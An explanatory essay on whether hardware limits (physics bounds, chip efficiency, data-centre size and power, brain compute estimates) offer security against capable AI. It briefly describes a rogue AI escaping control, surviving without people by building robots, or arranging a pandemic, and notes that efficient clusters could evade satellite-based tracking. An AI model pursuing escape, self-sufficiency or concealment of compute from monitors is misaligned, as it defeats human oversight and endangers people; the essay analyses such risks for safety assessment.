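# Whether physical hardware limits provide meaningful security against highly capable AI systems

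## The argument that hardware limits keep people safe

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on physical machines, which store a finite amount of data, perform a finite number of operations per second, use electricity and give off heat. Somebody also has to build them and pay for them. Some people find these limits reassuring when they hear predictions that an AI system will match or surpass the best scientists and engineers and then escape human control. They reason that such a system will never exist if it needs more hardware than anyone can assemble, and that if it needs a large but attainable amount, it will sit in a few very large buildings, where governments can find it and switch it off if necessary.

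This argument is appealing partly because physical limits would protect people without anyone having to enforce them, unlike a treaty that caps computing. So it matters how much of the reassurance comes from physics and how much comes from today's chips, budgets and building schedules, which are also real limits but change over time.

### The quantities involved

The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step. A machine's speed is the number of these it completes per second, written FLOP/s. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s completes about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, and a machine a tenth as fast takes ten days to do the same work.

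A slow machine can therefore make up for its lack of speed by running longer, at least where nobody needs the answer quickly. A shortage of memory, the amount of data a machine can hold ready for use, is harder to make up for, because a program that does not fit has to fetch its data from somewhere slower. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units, also limits speed. If a model fills 10 GB and the chip moves 1,000 GB/s, the chip can read the whole model at most 100 times a second, however fast its arithmetic.

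Training produces a model by adjusting the billions of numbers (the "weights") that determine what it does. Running the model, or inference, uses the finished weights. The amount of computing needed for each can differ enormously, and nobody knows how large the difference would be for a human-level system, meaning one that can do new scientific and technical work as well as a very able person. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes notes that a person takes about twenty years to become a competent engineer, so the learning takes some twenty times as much computing as one year of the work. He compares this with an estimate by the analyst Holden Karnofsky, apparently extrapolated from language models, that puts the same ratio at several hundred million. If the larger figure is right, a shortage of hardware could prevent nearly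 everyone from training such a system, while anyone with a copy of the weights could still run it. Byrnes expects such copies to leak sooner or later.

| Machine | Peak speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card (Nvidia RTX 4090) | 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 24 GB | 1,000 GB/s |
| Data-centre chip (Nvidia H100) | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 80 GB | about 3,350 GB/s |
| Large 2026 cluster (Colossus 2, Memphis) | about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | split among hundreds of thousands of chips | split likewise |

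The gap between the first two rows is smaller than it looks because the gaming card's speed is for 32-bit numbers, while the H100's is for 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and which chips process several times faster. *Colossus 2*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, lists the cluster's site at 1.112 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100. The cluster's speed is that number multiplied by the H100's peak speed. The same page estimates 946 megawatts of power for the computing equipment and a capital cost of $35.8 billion.

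### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A dangerous level of ability needs at least some amount of hardware.
2. That amount is unattainable, or else scarce and conspicuous.
3. The requirement will not fall within easy reach in the period that matters.
4. Nothing dangerous can be done with less.

Almost everybody can accept that dangerous AI requires some minimum amount of hardware. An essay called *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* tries to estimate that minimum. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities.) The essay's lower bound is the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory and a speed of about 25,000 FLOP/s. A typical vocabulary of 20,000 words would not fit in that memory uncompressed, let alone the definitions, so the essay considers it fairly certain that no program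 could make the machine dangerous on its own. Its upper bound is the ten fastest supercomputers of 2023, which ran at 60 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or more and which it says could almost certainly run something smarter than a person. The two bounds differ by a factor of 2.4 trillion, and the essay acknowledges having no way to narrow that range with the same confidence. The existence of a minimum is not reassuring while it could fall anywhere in that range.

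The claim that the hardware is out of reach has a strong and a weak version. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers made the strong claim while still a doctoral student, commenting online as tim_dettmers. He said the brain packs in computation many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more densely than any classical computer people will ever design, because silicon built that way would overheat and be impossible to manufacture. The weak version says only that the necessary machines are few and easy to see, which is plainly true of the biggest sites. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest tracked site, at New Carlisle in Indiana, can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than San Diego's average consumption. Epoch's researchers find such sites from satellite pictures, building permits and company statements, and often estimate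 their power from the visible cooling equipment. They report that the estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

Epoch warns, though, that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. Its researcher Ben Cottier estimates in *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) that the group's dataset covered only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026, or 5.2 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold. Most of the rest is presumably in ordinary commercial use and not hidden, but outsiders who rely on this kind of tracking could not say where it is.

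Another weakness of relying on scarcity is that small machines can be combined. Google's language model LaMDA had 137 billion weights. At four bytes each, they would not fit in the 24 GB of memory on one gaming card, but *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* calculates that they would fit across 23 cards. For this reason, the essay recommends setting any legal limit on a single machine at least a thousand times below the level people believe to be dangerous.

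The amount of computation a task requires can change over time, mostly because better software can do the same job with less arithmetic. People who rely on hardware limits tend to say little about this. They often reason from how much computation today's systems use, which depends on how those systems are programmed as well as on the task.

The last premise usually goes unstated, and I suspect it is the easiest to overlook because "dangerous" and "human-level" sound like the same threshold. Byrnes thinks AI becomes dangerous at about the point where it can do innovative science, because one or a few such systems could probably arrange the release of a new and deadly pandemic. A machine with a narrower range of abilities than a person might reach that point with less hardware. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who observed in 2018 that a computation much smaller than an insect's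 brain plays chess far better than any person. Christiano thought it "quite conceivable" that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would far outcompete people at both. This is speculation, as his wording indicates, but it means that an estimate of the hardware needed for a mind with the full range of human abilities would not settle how little hardware a dangerous machine could need.

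### Three kinds of limit

A fundamental limit is set by the laws of physics and applies to any technology. The best known is the Landauer limit, the minimum energy a machine must give off as heat when it erases one bit. An engineering limit is set by the kinds of machine people know how to build. A supply limit is set by how many chips and how much power exist or can be added in a given time. These three limits can be very far apart, and a proof about one does not show where the others are.

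The physicist Dan Roberts discusses all three limits, under slightly different names, in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*. His fundamental limit is gravity, because about 10³⁷ graphics chips piled together would collapse into a black hole. That is about thirty orders of magnitude more than the largest cluster of 2026. His engineering limit is the size of silicon transistors, which he says can shrink by only another factor of four before heat starts to cause errors. His supply limit is money. When the machines that trained the leading models cost around $100 million, he estimated that the cost could rise tenfold two or three more times before only governments could pay, and that very big companies could reach $10 billion. Colossus 2 is already past the second tenfold increase.

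Having found the black hole, Roberts asks the right question about it: does any worrying ability become possible at 10³⁷ chips that is impossible at 10³⁶? For answering questions from the whole of human knowledge, or for doing science, he sees no sign that physics gets in the way, since people do science with no chips at all. He concludes that physical limits matter a good deal to anyone who pictures AI as an infinitely powerful god and probably not at all to anyone who pictures it as a technology. (On whether an AI could create artificial life, he says that he does not know.)

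Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, has since given the most forceful recent statement of the case that hardware stands in the way. It deserves a fair hearing, not least because he made his name with methods for fitting models onto cheaper chips. His argument goes in steps:

- Useful computation has to bring distant data together, and the cost of moving data grows with the square of the distance. As transistors shrink, arithmetic gets cheap and memory becomes the expensive part.
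- Graphics chips stopped improving in performance per unit of cost around 2018. The gains since then came from one-off tricks, such as using 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers, and those tricks are nearly used up.
- Steady improvement in AI needs exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to pay for that growth, and now money has to.
- So there are one or perhaps two years of scaling left, and a superintelligence (a system well beyond human ability) could not escape the problem, because improving itself would take resources too.

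Dettmers calls this a physical limit. The first step of his argument rests on physics, the second on engineering, and the third mainly on cost. If all of it is correct, building ever larger systems out of chips like today's will soon become unaffordable. That would not show that physics forbids a dangerous system, or that such a system has to be larger than those that already exist. The same essay also contains evidence against relying on hardware limits for safety. Dettmers remarks that two small Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, match the performance of the leading laboratories without needing many resources, and he expects better software to let others run large models as efficiently as the leaders do. He means this as a warning to investors in data centres, but it also weakens the case that hardware will keep dangerous systems rare.

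His engineering claim is also disputed. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on low-level chip software, replies that leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and that running models often uses less than 10%. Together AI sells computing services, so it has an interest in making this argument. Even on Fu's figures, perfect use of the same chips would speed up training by a factor of five at most.

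### What a limit might secure

If a hardware limit does bind, it might prevent a dangerous system from existing, cap how capable the system gets, slow its growth, or keep the number of people who can run one small. Those who cite hardware limits do not always say which of these effects they mean, and each requires different evidence.

For instance, suppose a dangerous system needed 100,000 H100-equivalents to run. In Epoch AI's dated list of large sites, one had reached that size by September 2024, and more than twenty, held by about ten companies, had done so by early June 2026. The requirement would therefore have prevented the system from existing only until autumn 2024, though it would still keep the number of possible operators low. Nobody could infer from it how capable the system might become at a site ten times as large. Now suppose instead that the system ran on one gaming card,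 but that no machine of any size could make it much more capable than a very able person. Its ability would be reliably limited, but anyone with such a card could run it.

Hardware limits can also restrict a rogue system's growth without preventing it from existing. Byrnes considers a system that wants to survive without people, and so has to repair power supplies and build robots out of salvaged parts. If one chip can steer one robot, two robots can build four and four can build eight. If each robot needs 10,000 high-end chips to steer it in real time, he writes, this scenario basically fails. The system would exist and might be lethal in either case, but in the second it would depend on a working human economy for a long time. That would give it a reason to keep people alive, though not necessarily to treat them well.

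### When the protection is meaningful

Hardware limits provide security only if they keep AI below a dangerous level of capability. A ceiling at a thousand times human ability would not prevent any of the harms people worry about. Byrnes doubts that people would be safe just because responsible organisations with large clusters would always have better systems than careless people with small ones. Causing a pandemic takes a certain absolute level of skill, and he sees no guarantee that the stronger side would use its advantage to protect everyone else.

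The limit also has to last long enough to matter, and here a rough calculation is possible. Let R be the hardware a dangerous system needs and A the largest amount anyone has. If A doubles every *a* months and better software halves R every *b* months, the limit gives way after

T = log₂(R/A) ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b*) months.

Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, without software progress, the largest site would meet a hardware requirement ten times today's record in about 23 months. If software also halved the requirement once a year (a figure chosen only for illustration), that would take about 15 months. Without software progress, a requirement a million times today's record would take more than eleven years to meet. It is doubtful that building could continue at this rate for that long, since Epoch AI's *Frontier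 labs don't use most AI compute* puts spending on AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion a year already.

If Dettmers is right and hardware growth stalls, 1/*a* drops to zero. Only software improvements then weaken the limit, until R reaches the hardware threshold, which is the minimum hardware the best possible program would need to run such a system. The protection lasts if that threshold is higher than what people already own. If it is lower, the limit only delays such a system, for a period that depends on how fast software improves.

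## What physics and chip engineering allow

Today's computers are so far from the theoretical physical limits on heat, speed and memory that those limits don't constrain anyone building them. The limits of the silicon chips people know how to make are much closer, and specialists disagree about how much further those chips can improve.

### Heat and the Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat a machine must give off when it erases one bit. This minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, about the energy it takes to lift an apple one metre, is enough for 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures at this limit.

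The limit exists because the basic laws of motion never turn two different states into the same state. When a machine resets a bit to 0, the difference between a former 0 and a former 1 has to be preserved somewhere. Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that the machine has only moved the information if the difference ends up in another bit, but has erased the bit and warmed its surroundings if the difference ends up in the random motion of molecules.

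A logical step must release heat only if it loses information. John von Neumann had speculated in the 1950s that every step must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, but some steps lose no information. The operation NOT, for example, turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input can be worked out from the output, and there is no minimum heat. AND gives 1 only when both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, so AND loses information and must release some heat.

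### Computing without erasing

Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine can carry out any computation using only steps that lose no information. One such step, the Toffoli gate, takes in three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it comes out as the AND of the other two, which the machine still has, so it has erased nothing. The energy for the step can come from a store such as a battery and return to it afterwards. Landauer's limit therefore sets no minimum energy loss per operation for a computer built this way, called a reversible computer.

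Reversible computing faces several practical obstacles. A Toffoli gate outputs three bits where an ordinary AND gate outputs one, and the extra bits accumulate in memory. Erasing them would dissipate the energy that the design was meant to save. The usual remedy is to copy the answer and then run the computation backwards until the working memory is blank again, which takes extra time and memory. Reversible circuits are also slower. An ordinary transistor discharges quickly and loses most of the stored energy as heat, whereas a circuit that recovers the energy has to move the charge gradually. Finally, real machines make errors, and correcting them requires erasing information.

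Lloyd reports that engineers have built reversible circuits that give off considerably less heat than conventional ones, but these circuits are still far from ordinary use. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) leaves reversible designs out of its estimate for CMOS, the standard silicon chip technology, because chip makers would have to redesign their devices substantially to keep all the signals synchronized.

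### Speed and memory

A computer's energy also limits its speed. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a quantum system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible level, needs at least h/(4E) seconds to change into a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the old one. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A step of computation is a change of this kind, so a machine can complete at most 4E/h steps per second.

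An appendix to *Spacetime foam* (2008) gives the proof in a few lines. Let S(t) measure the overlap between the system's state at the start and its state at time t. S is 1 at the start and 0 once the two states are fully distinguishable. The real part of S is a weighted average of cos(Eₙt/ħ) over the system's energy levels Eₙ, where ħ is h/2π. For any x that is zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Averaging this over the energy levels gives

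Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S.

When S is 0, its real and imaginary parts are both 0, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, or t ≥ h/4E.

The E in this formula is energy that the machine holds and does not use up by computing. A bit that flips in a nanosecond, about the speed of a current chip, needs only 1.7 × 10⁻²⁵ joules, some 17,000 times less than the Landauer minimum for erasing it at room temperature. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies which systems can reach the speed limit and proves that a "faithful" state, one that contains some share of every state available to the system, never does. Thermal noise produces such states, so a warm machine would always fall at least slightly short.

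The best-known limit on memory is the Bekenstein bound, which Jacob Bekenstein found in 1981. A sphere of radius R that contains total energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, this gives about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Ordinary thermodynamics sets a much tighter limit for the same kilogram.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

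Lloyd applied such limits to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its total energy, by E = mc², is 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, which limits it to 4E/h, or 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ steps per second. Dividing the energy among more circuits would not raise this rate, since each circuit would run proportionally slower. He estimated the computer's maximum memory at 2.1 × 10³¹ bits by counting the states the kilogram could be in if all of it turned into radiation.

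Such a computer would run at nearly 600 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. He calculates that it would overheat if it made more than about one error in ten billion steps. Even at that rate, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the Sun's power output, would have to pass through it to carry the errors away. He takes this as a sign that any real machine would have to run slower.

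Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more useful here because it doesn't require turning the computer into a fireball. A kilogram holds about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and could switch 10¹⁵ times a second, the total would be about 10⁴⁰ steps per second. Colossus 2, the large cluster in Memphis, reaches about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. A step in Lloyd's sense changes a single bit, while a FLOP involves many, but even if one FLOP took 10,000 steps, the kilogram would be more than fourteen orders of magnitude faster than the cluster.

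Nobody knows how to build anything like this, and Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone ever will. Reading 10²³ bits one after another, at 10¹² bits per second, would take thousands of years. Lloyd's evidence that the limits are physically meaningful comes from quantum computers with fewer than ten bits, which stored one bit per nucleus and flipped it as fast as the theorem permits for the energy involved.

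### How far a present chip is from the Landauer limit

The Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts. That is 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Comparing this with the Landauer limit requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases, which depends on how much of the chip's design is treated as fixed.

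A 16-bit operation takes in two 16-bit numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least about 16 bits. A higher estimate counts every transistor that switches as one erasure. Ho and colleagues estimate that a simple 16-bit multiplier has about 4,800 transistors, and typically about a tenth of a circuit's transistors switch in any one cycle, which gives 480 erasures. The H100 has far more transistors, about 148,000 for every 16-bit operation it completes in a cycle, because much of the chip is used for other things, such as control and arithmetic in other number formats. If a tenth of those switch, the count is 14,800 erasures per operation.

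| What counts as erased | Bits | Landauer cost at 300 K | H100's actual cost compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information lost between inputs and result | 16 | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ J | about 15 million times (7.2 orders of magnitude) |
| Every switch in a simple multiplier | 480 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | about 500,000 times (5.7 orders) |
| Every switch in the H100 as built | 14,800 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ J | about 17,000 times (4.2 orders) |

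The gap is between four and seven orders of magnitude, assuming the chip runs at its peak speed. A chip that draws full power but does only a fifth of its possible arithmetic uses five times as much energy per useful operation, which widens the gap by another 0.7 orders of magnitude.

### How much better ordinary chips can become

Current kinds of chips can't close most of that gap. A transistor that held its bit with only the Landauer energy would keep losing it to thermal noise, so reliable storage needs perhaps ten to a hundred times more. Wiring is a bigger problem, because the chip has to charge a wire each time a signal travels along it, and wires have not improved the way transistors have.

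Ho and colleagues therefore add up two costs, one for switching transistors and one for charging wires:

energy per operation = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

They estimate how far each quantity could be pushed for arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, the shortest now in serious use:

- Q, the heat from one transistor switch, could be anywhere from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules.
- N, the number of switches per operation, ranges from 30 to 3,000. The low figure comes from a bare 4-bit multiplier of about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. They assume one charged wire for each switch.
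- L, the length of wire per switch, is about 240 nanometres now and could fall to between 190 and 12.5.
- C, the capacitance of a metre of wire (how much charge it takes up per volt), has hardly changed in fifteen years. They allow for anything from no improvement to a tenfold one.
- V, the supply voltage, is about 0.7 volts now and could fall to between 0.6 and 0.1.

They then drew values at random from these ranges many times over and looked at the spread of results. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so they divide by 16 to get a figure for 16-bit numbers, 2.9 × 10¹⁴. That is about 207 times better than the H100. The uncertainty is large, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, so a ceiling of 40 times or 1,000 times would be no great surprise. (They print the Landauer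 limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but the slip is far smaller than the ranges they work with.)

For chips doing 32-bit arithmetic, the number of operations per joule doubled about every 2.7 years in the fifteen years before the paper. At that pace, a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years, but it may well take longer. The industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues use projects that the spacing of transistors will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, with no change in capacitance and a supply voltage of about 0.6 volts. If wires shorten in step with the transistors, the energy needed to charge them falls by a factor of only about 1.7. The rest of the 207-fold gain would have to come from designs with less overhead or from advances not projected in the roadmap.

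However, the ceiling applies to one family of machines. The estimate leaves out reversible circuits, analogue computing, optical connections between components, carbon nanotube wiring, and chips that do arithmetic inside the memory. Some of these are attempts to get rid of the wiring overhead that dominates the estimate.

### Dettmers's argument, premise by premise

Dettmers thinks the practical ceiling is much closer than a factor of 200. His essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* starts from the difficulty of moving data. As evidence, he points to caches, the small, fast memories on the processor itself. A chip's larger caches use the same technology as its smallest one but are slower only because signals have to travel further. He says that designers could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations per second, but that nobody could supply it with data fast enough for it to be useful.

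The energy figures that Ho and colleagues collected support him. A 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Fetching one bit from the chip's main memory takes about 5, so fetching a 16-bit number takes more than 500 times as much energy as using it once. The growth with the square of distance that he describes holds for the delay along a plain wire, but the energy in the formula above grows only in proportion to length. Engineers also insert amplifiers into long wires to keep the delay closer to proportional. These corrections are minor, and he is right that data movement is the main constraint on present chips.

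He also makes a much bigger claim, that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is close to physically optimal because it combines the simplest way to process nearby information with the simplest way to pool distant information. He offers no calculation to support this. A design could move data as efficiently as possible on a given chip and still waste much of that data, for instance by needing far more examples than necessary to learn something.

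His next premise is that linear progress needs exponential resources, because resources take up space, so pooling more of them in one place gets steadily harder, and because ideas within a field overlap, so each new one adds less than the last. His main example is particle physics, where experiments cost billions and mostly rule theories out. The pattern is common, but its implications depend on the scale on which progress is linear. If a system completes each step of a task correctly 99% of the time, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing one of about 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point in reliability per step thus allows tasks ten times as long, and task length is probably closer to what people worry about.

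The premise about chips is partly right and partly overstated. Dettmers credits the gains since 2018 to one-off features, including shorter number formats, faster memory and circuits specialised for multiplying blocks of numbers. The gains from shorter formats are clearly limited. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the data to be moved by a factor of four, and a format cannot shrink below one bit. Dettmers knows this limit well, as his own research on which short formats work best has already gone into Nvidia's chips. But the doubling every 2.7 years that Ho and colleagues cite is for arithmetic at a fixed 32 bits and covers several years after 2018, so something other than shorter numbers was still improving, at least in energy if not in cost.

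These premises lead him to forecast one, maybe two more years of scaling. He still sees useful hardware gains only in how chips are combined into racks and data centres, and he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

His title is a broader claim than that. He holds that AGI must by definition include physical work, and much of his case against it is that robots learn slowly and that data from the physical world is expensive to collect. Under this definition, a program that could design a pathogen but could not do physical work such as folding laundry would not count as AGI. Even if he is right that AGI in this sense will not happen, an AI system could still be dangerous.

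### Fu's reply

Dan Fu's post *Yes, AGI Can Happen* discusses wasted chip capacity. Eliminating that waste would speed up training at most fivefold. Together AI's summary of the post also mentions training with 4-bit numbers. Halving the length of the numbers typically doubles a chip's speed, so perfect use of the chip and a move from 8 bits to 4 would together give about a tenfold gain. This fits the company's claim that better design can unlock "the next order of magnitude". It would also leave no further number formats on Dettmers's list to move to.

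Others agree that much capacity goes unused. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes analysts for counting theoretical peak speeds when most of that capacity is never used. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, who founded a chip industry analysis firm, argues that designing models, low-level software and chips together can turn several twofold gains into a hundredfold one. This claim comes from a podcast on an investor's website, so it should carry limited weight.

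When a chip runs a model, the share of the waste that software can recover depends on Dettmers's own premise. An H100 can do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers but can fetch only about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second from memory, so to stay busy it has to do about 600 operations on each byte it fetches. When a model with 8-bit weights answers a single user, the chip fetches each weight once for every word or piece of a word and does only two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. It therefore does about 0.3% of the arithmetic it could do. If it serves 300 users at once, it can use each fetched weight for all of them, which can keep the arithmetic units busy.

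Fu observes that running a model often uses less than 10% of a chip's capacity. This is largely due to the time spent moving data. Operators with many simultaneous users can recover most of the loss by grouping requests, but someone running one copy for one purpose mostly cannot, unless a different kind of model or chip becomes available. Dettmers similarly says that deploying large models efficiently currently depends on having a large user base.

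The fivefold headroom looks more real for training, but the largest single site has been doubling in size about every seven months, and at that pace the headroom would be used up in about sixteen months. If Dettmers is right about everything else, the headroom in Fu's reply would delay the end of scaling by only a year or two.

Fu also calls current models a lagging indicator, an argument that bears more directly on the forecast. His reason is that the models people were using in late 2025 had been trained on older hardware, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had barely begun to contribute. A disappointing year for models would therefore be weak evidence about the chips delivered that year.

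Dettmers and Fu met in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). According to the episode's description, Dettmers again stressed the movement of data between memory and processor, and Fu the unused capacity. They were closer on what AI can already do. Fu thought AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) had crossed a threshold even in his own speciality, writing low-level chip code, and Dettmers urged people to use agents or be left behind. The description lists more varied hardware, small specialised models, and alternatives to the transformer among the things to watch in 2026. An alternative that did much better on the same chips would count against Dettmers's claim that the transformer is close to optimal.

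### The forecast in 2026

Dettmers published his forecast on 10 December 2025, so the period it covers ends between December 2026 and December 2027. It is too early to say whether the forecast is right, but parts of it can be checked.

The gains from smaller number formats are running out, much as he described. In tests for SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 16T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance*, most set-ups ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 with its original weights, which are a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. 4-bit numbers are therefore already in commercial use, and switching to them cannot provide the same gain again.

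Data centre construction has not slowed. SemiAnalysis counts 60 gigawatts being built and expects 50 gigawatts of additions in 2027, though it is less sure about 2028. This is consistent with Dettmers's view. He claims that bigger training runs will stop being worthwhile, but he considers the current building programme reasonable because so many people want to run models.

The stronger models of 2026 do not settle the matter either, because he accepts that larger models are better and expects improvements from software to continue. It would count against his view if larger training runs, rather than better methods, still brought large gains at an affordable price after 2027. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which caused a gain, since companies usually change a model's size and methods at the same time.

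Some of the best evidence for gains without new hardware comes from Dettmers himself. In January 2026 he described his work on a model with 8 billion weights that at first solved almost none of the problems on SWE-bench, a test made of real software bugs. The model often miscopied the names of functions. When a simple search replaced each wrong name with the closest real one, it solved 7% of the problems. Making sure it closed its commands correctly raised this to 14%, and similar fixes raised it to 24%, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o under comparable conditions at the time. The model's size and the chips stayed the same. Later, starting with only 32 graphics chips, his team trained a model of 32 billion weights to match a stronger one on a particular body of code, using training examples that took 19 chip-days to generate.

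### What a ceiling would do for safety

Lloyd's figures imply that a kilogram of ordinary matter could in principle outperform the largest computing clusters by many orders of magnitude, so the laws of physics do not rule out machines far faster than today's. This is a reason not to rely on fundamental physical limits for security, but it is not evidence that such machines are coming, and it should otherwise change a reader's beliefs very little.

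A low engineering ceiling would matter more, mainly through its effect on how much power future machines need. If the central estimate by Ho and colleagues is right and chip makers eventually reach that ceiling, chips will perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per joule, a quarter of the 4-bit figure. The chips in a cluster as fast as Colossus 2, whose speed is measured in 8-bit operations, would then need about 2 megawatts, whereas Colossus 2 now needs 946. Epoch AI already finds sites below 100 megawatts hard to detect, so such a cluster could be far easier to hide. If Dettmers is right that chips have essentially stopped improving, an equally fast cluster will still need hundreds of megawatts and remain visible from space. That would help anyone who wants to monitor large training runs.

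A stop to hardware progress would not make the chips already in use any less capable. How much protection it would give depends on how much hardware a dangerous AI system needs, which neither Dettmers nor Fu estimates. Most estimates start with the human brain, the only system known to have human-level intelligence.

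## How much computing the human brain does

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, uses about 20 watts and can do original science, so the laws of physics allow human-level intelligence in a system of that size. If human-level AI turns out to need a computer the size of a building, the reason must be the technology or the software.

The brain's existence doesn't show that silicon chips can ever do the same work at the same size and power, or even at an affordable size. Dettmers could still be right that no computer people design will pack in computation as densely. People may also never work out the brain's algorithm. A better design might need less hardware than a brain does, so the brain doesn't set a minimum. A few thinkers, including the physicist Roger Penrose, doubt that a digital computer can do everything a brain does, but the estimates below assume, as most scientists do, that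 it can.

Working out how many chips would match a human brain requires an estimate of the brain's computing in FLOP/s. Joseph Carlsmith attempted one in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. He looked for a speed that would be enough, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task the brain can. Carlsmith trained in philosophy, and he consulted more than 30 experts, mostly neuroscientists.

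He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in the area is steel. A builder might work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel and find that 100,000 are enough. A better design might need far fewer, but the builder can't learn how many from the steel bridge.

### Counting synapses and spikes

The brain has roughly 100 billion nerve cells, or neurons. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fibre to synapses, which are its junctions with other neurons. A spike that arrives at a synapse makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to send a spike of its own. The size of that effect is the synapse's weight, much like a weight in an artificial neural network.

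Carlsmith's "mechanistic" method estimates the arithmetic needed to model this signalling:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

- Most estimates of the number of synapses fall between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, or 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron.
- He puts the average rate at 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but spikes use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the average in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is about 0.16 per second, and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.
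- He allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. One FLOP is enough to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The higher figure covers another researcher's estimate that it takes 40 FLOP to model how a spike's effect rises and fades, and leaves some margin for other complications.

The low end is 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the high end is 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷. Two of the four orders of magnitude between them come from uncertainty about how many spikes arrive at synapses each second, and the other two from uncertainty about how much computing a synapse does per spike.

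A simulation also has to compute when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of synapses for every neuron, but simulations usually update every neuron many times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived, so neurons and synapses require similar amounts of computing.

| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| A unit like those in artificial neural networks, updated 100 times a second | 100 | 10¹³ |
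| Izhikevich's simplified spiking model, updated 1,000 times a second | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of charged particles, updated 10,000 times a second | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| A seven-layer neural network that imitates one very detailed simulated neuron | about 2 × 10¹⁰ | about 2 × 10²¹ |

Carlsmith's best guess is that the Hodgkin–Huxley model is already more detailed than necessary, so he keeps 10¹⁷ as the high end. The figure in the last row is about 20,000 times higher. It comes from work that was unpublished when he wrote, in which Beniaguev and colleagues trained networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. They needed the large network only when the simulation included NMDA receptors. Without them, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

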